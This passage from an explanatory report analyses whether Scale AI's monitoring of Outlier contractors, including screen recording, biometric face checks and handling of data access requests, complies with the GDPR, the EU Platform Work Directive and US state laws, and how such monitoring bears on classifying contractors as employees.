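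Scale should easily meet the first condition. The GDPR's preamble names fraud prevention as a legitimate interest, and the account trade that AlgorithmWatch investigated shows that Outlier has fraud to prevent. Protecting the medical details in a ChatGPT user's conversation is also a legitimate interest.

Necessity is harder to show. Scale would have to explain why gold tasks, expert reviewers and a paste log limited to the task page aren't enough. Even if only screenshots can reveal a chatbot in another tab, Scale could record a random tenth of sessions, or only those of people whose work looks suspicious. For a contractor who works 20 hours a week, recording a tenth of that time would produce 120 images a week instead of 1,200.

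The lack of public evidence about cheating on Outlier counts against Scale, because the GDPR makes the company responsible for demonstrating that it complies. Scale may have figures on how many cheats it could have caught only with screenshots, and it could give them to a regulator in confidence. If it has never compared recording with less intrusive checks, it will have trouble showing that it needs to record.

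A French decision suggests how a regulator might weigh the third condition. In December 2024 the French authority, CNIL, fined a real-estate company €40,000 for excessive monitoring of its staff. To measure working time and productivity, the company's software counted periods without keyboard or mouse activity and took regular screenshots, which could capture private emails and passwords. Scale has a stronger argument when it records a project to protect clients' secrets, but not when it uses the same images to check that contractors are paid for the right number of minutes. Scale's contractors also work on their own computers, where a screenshot is more likely to show something private.

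In Scale's favour, it tells contributors about the screen recording, normally deletes the images after a week, and lets people choose projects without it. A regulator could reasonably accept recording on a few very confidential projects but reject it as a routine check on ordinary writing tasks.

### Face scans and free consent

Scale's policy gives legitimate interest as the legal basis for identity checks, but under the GDPR that can't justify the face measurements by itself. Article 9 has its own list of exceptions for biometric data, and legitimate interest isn't on it. Explicit consent seems to be the exception that fits best, and Scale might obtain it on a separate screen during the check.

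Scale can't easily pass the responsibility to Persona. When Persona verifies someone for a business customer, the customer decides how and why to use the data and Persona acts on the customer's behalf, according to Persona's *Processor Privacy Policy* (2026).

Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, and the preamble says it isn't if a person can't refuse without suffering for it. European regulators doubt that employees can usually consent freely to monitoring by their employer. Outlier's contractors aren't formally employees, and someone who also works for two other platforms can refuse more easily than Clara could when she needed money for rent. But if refusing a face scan means losing the account, few contractors who depend on Outlier have a free choice.

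Scale could largely solve this problem by offering everyone another way to prove their identity. Its policy promises an alternative only "under certain circumstances". An employee could compare a contractor's face with their passport on a video call, without software measuring the face. If staff time cost $25 an hour, a ten-minute call would cost a little over $4, and monthly calls would cost about $50 a year for each contractor who preferred them. Scale could afford that for a mathematician who earns $50 an hour, but not for someone who uses their account only twice.

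Scale would also have to justify keeping the measurements for up to two years after a contributor's last visit. According to its *Controller Privacy Policy*, Persona deletes facial geometry once it completes a check for which it is the responsible company. Scale could compare each new selfie with the passport photograph and then delete the measurements. It might want to keep them to recognise a banned contractor who returns under another name, but that is a different purpose from checking that the current account holder is at the keyboard.

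### What workers can find out by asking

The third grievance, over the four allegedly unanswered requests that Popular AI describes, may be the simplest to decide. If Scale received valid requests and missed the deadline, it broke the rule, however justified its monitoring was. It can extend the one-month deadline by two months for complex requests, but it has to tell the person. It can also ask for proof of identity, though that would look odd when it already holds the person's passport and face scan.

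An access request can uncover documents that workers have never seen. For *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026), Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues helped five former workers in Kenya and Nigeria request the data that two outsourcing companies, Teleperformance and Sama, held about them. Teleperformance has its headquarters in Paris, and Sama, based in San Francisco, has offices in the Netherlands. Workers at the same company made the same request but got quite different results.

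| Worker | Company | What the company supplied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Teleperformance | A retention policy, a data collection form and an appointment letter |
| 2 | Teleperformance | A retention policy and a data collection form, but no contract |
| 3 | Teleperformance | A data collection form, a contract and an offer letter |
| 4 | Sama | Four folders, including a contract and confidentiality agreement, but no payslips |
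| 5 | Sama | Four folders, including a contract, confidentiality agreement and more training records |

One worker's contract with Teleperformance gave the job title as "Swahili customer representative", but the job turned out to include content moderation. Teleperformance and Sama both offered bonuses of up to 20% of monthly pay for meeting targets that the contracts didn't specify. One worker at Sama received a performance rating of 0 and a pay rise of 1,400 Kenyan shillings in the same annual review. Sama's confidentiality agreement covered information about employees and lasted for five years after they left, which could discourage them from discussing their working conditions.

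Teleperformance also told one worker that it had held attendance records, performance reviews, CCTV footage and browsing history, but deleted them 12 or 20 months after the worker's account was closed. A suspended contractor who hopes to contest the decision may therefore find that such records have been deleted if they wait too long to ask for them.

The process took from November 2024 to March 2025. The workers sent up to three follow-up requests, but only one worker got more information as a result. Teleperformance's online form had preset options and a no-reply address, and one link it sent was broken. Five workers are too few to show how outsourcing companies usually respond, and the researchers present the study as a proof of concept.

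Tighanimine and colleagues are less convincing when they argue that the GDPR applies to any company that sends personal data into or out of the EU. Whether it applies depends mainly on whether the company has an establishment in the EU whose activities involve the data, or targets or monitors people there. Teleperformance and Sama, which both have European offices, did answer, but a Kenyan contractor working for a purely American platform might have no such right. Outlier's contractors in Vienna or Milan are in a much stronger position, because the GDPR covers companies abroad that monitor people's behaviour in the EU.

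A contractor on Outlier could ask for reviewers' scores, fraud flags, session recordings and the notes behind a suspension. The platform can't ignore the request, but it can withhold some details, such as the answers to gold tasks still in use, to protect other people or trade secrets. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam ruled that Uber had deactivated several drivers over alleged fraud with little real human involvement, and ordered the company to tell them more about the decisions. An accused contractor in the Netherlands could make a similar argument.

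### Making a US company comply

A favourable decision might help only the workers who complained. In an earlier case, Austria's regulator ordered Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, to delete one complainant's data but issued no fine or general ban, according to IAPP's *Austria's DPA rules on Clearview AI's data processing*. noyb's lawyer objected that everyone else in Austria would apparently have to complain too.

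The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) reports that other European authorities fined Clearview but that, according to noyb, the company, which has no office in the EU, never paid. Scale would find it harder to ignore a ruling because it recruits in Europe, needs European languages and expertise, and sells to companies with large businesses there. A regulator can also order a company to stop using data unlawfully. Such an order might matter more to Scale than a fine if clients began to doubt whether they could use its European contractors' work.

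### New rights for platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) addresses several of these disputes more directly than the GDPR. It applies to work performed in the EU, wherever the platform is based, and covers online work as well as deliveries and taxi rides. Outlier's European contractors appear to be covered. Scale organises paid work by individuals for clients, which is close to the directive's definition of a labour platform, though it could argue that it sells finished datasets instead. A man in Nairobi using a Spanish account would not be covered, because he does the work outside the EU.

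The directive's rules on data and automated decisions protect self-employed people too. A platform's automated systems may not process private conversations or data about a person's emotional state, or collect data while the person is neither working nor offering to work. Minute-by-minute screenshots of the whole screen could easily include a private conversation, so a platform would be safer recording only the task window. Mercor's activity tracking would also have to stop when a contractor stops work.

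Under the directive, a platform may compare a new selfie with data the same person supplied earlier, provided the GDPR allows it, but it may not establish who someone is by searching a database of other people's biometric data. That would rule out searching for one face across all of Outlier's accounts. Such a search could catch a trader posing as several people, but it would miss a trader like Felix, who uses willing account owners with different faces.

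Suspended contractors also get more protection. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account, and the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The contractor can ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. Outlier's notice that automated detections may lead to suspension could fit these rules if a person examines the evidence and makes the decision. A platform that emails a contractor about a suspension but refuses to say what they did wrong would break the rules. Platforms worried about teaching cheats to avoid detection could often give a reason, such as "your answer to this task was copied from a chatbot", without describing every signal they use.

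Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A contractor generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so contractors in countries that missed the deadline may have to rely on the GDPR for now. The complaints against Scale predate the deadline and concern data protection law.

### American rules

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR, so a contractor's rights depend heavily on state law. Illinois has the best-known biometric law, which requires companies to publish a data retention policy. Before collecting measurements of people's faces, companies must also tell them why and get a written release. Individuals can sue for $1,000 if a company breaks these rules negligently, or $5,000 if it does so recklessly or intentionally.

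Illinois treats pressure from an employer differently from the GDPR, since its definition of a valid release includes one that an employee signs "as a condition of employment". A platform that explains its face scans and gets a signature may therefore comply in Illinois with a consent form that a European regulator would reject. Companies that don't comply also now face lower damages for repeated scans. In 2023 the state's supreme court ruled that each scan could be a separate violation, so a contractor scanned monthly for a year could have recovered $12,000. In 2024 the legislature limited this to a single recovery for repeated scans by the same method, or $1,000 in this example.

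California's privacy law has fully covered workers, including independent contractors, since 2023. Contractors can ask large companies what data they hold and opt out of having it shared for targeted advertising. The objection to Outlier's advertising trackers is therefore weaker in California than in Europe, where a company generally needs permission first. New York requires employers to tell new hires in writing that the company may monitor their internet use, email and calls. The law protects employees, so a platform can argue that it doesn't have to notify its contractors.

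### How monitoring can make a contractor look like an employee

Courts deciding whether someone is an employee usually look at how the company controls the work, whatever the contract calls the person. A homeowner can inspect a painted wall without becoming the painter's employer. If the homeowner also set the painter's hours, filmed all of the work and deducted pay for pauses, the painter would look more like an employee.

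Gold tasks and reviews mostly check the finished work. Screen recordings, idle-time deductions and fixed hours like those Uber set for its AI contractors come closer to controlling how or when the work is done. Face checks also weaken the claim that contractors run their own businesses, because someone who is truly self-employed can often send a substitute. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court relied heavily on this right when it ruled that Deliveroo's riders weren't in an employment relationship. Outlier tries to make sure that nobody else can do a contractor's work, though a platform may need to do that to sell verified expertise.

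Other facts support the platforms' position that these workers are not employees. Outlier's contractors can refuse tasks, choose when to work and take jobs with competitors. A company may also record a contractor's screen to protect a client's secrets without telling the contractor how to do the task. Monitoring is therefore evidence of employment, but it is rarely enough by itself to prove it.

The Platform Work Directive makes monitoring records more useful to contractors in Europe. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone under national law, courts and authorities must presume an employment relationship. The platform then has to disprove it. A contractor could use an access request to obtain the activity scores and time records that show this control.

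To treat someone as an independent contractor for most purposes under California employment law, a company must prove that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business and has an independent trade in the same kind of work. Monitoring bears on the first condition, but Scale may have more trouble with the second, since it sells training data and its contractors produce it. It could reply that it runs a marketplace and that its contractors' real trades are mathematics, law or writing. Scale's staff privacy policy, which appears in Scale AI's *Scale Main Services Agreement*, already excludes people who complete tasks as independent contractors of Smart Ecosystem, the affiliate behind Outlier.

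Workers have challenged that arrangement in court. TechCrunch reported that two former Outlier workers filed separate suits in California in December 2024 and January 2025, alleging that Scale had underpaid them and wrongly classified them as contractors. The law firm Clarkson represents AI gig workers in suits against Scale and several similar platforms, according to The Guardian's *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps*. The US Department of Labor also investigated whether Scale complied with federal wage law, but dropped the investigation in May 2025. Suits like these often end in settlements, which can pay workers for lost wages without a ruling on whether the platform has to treat future contractors as employees.
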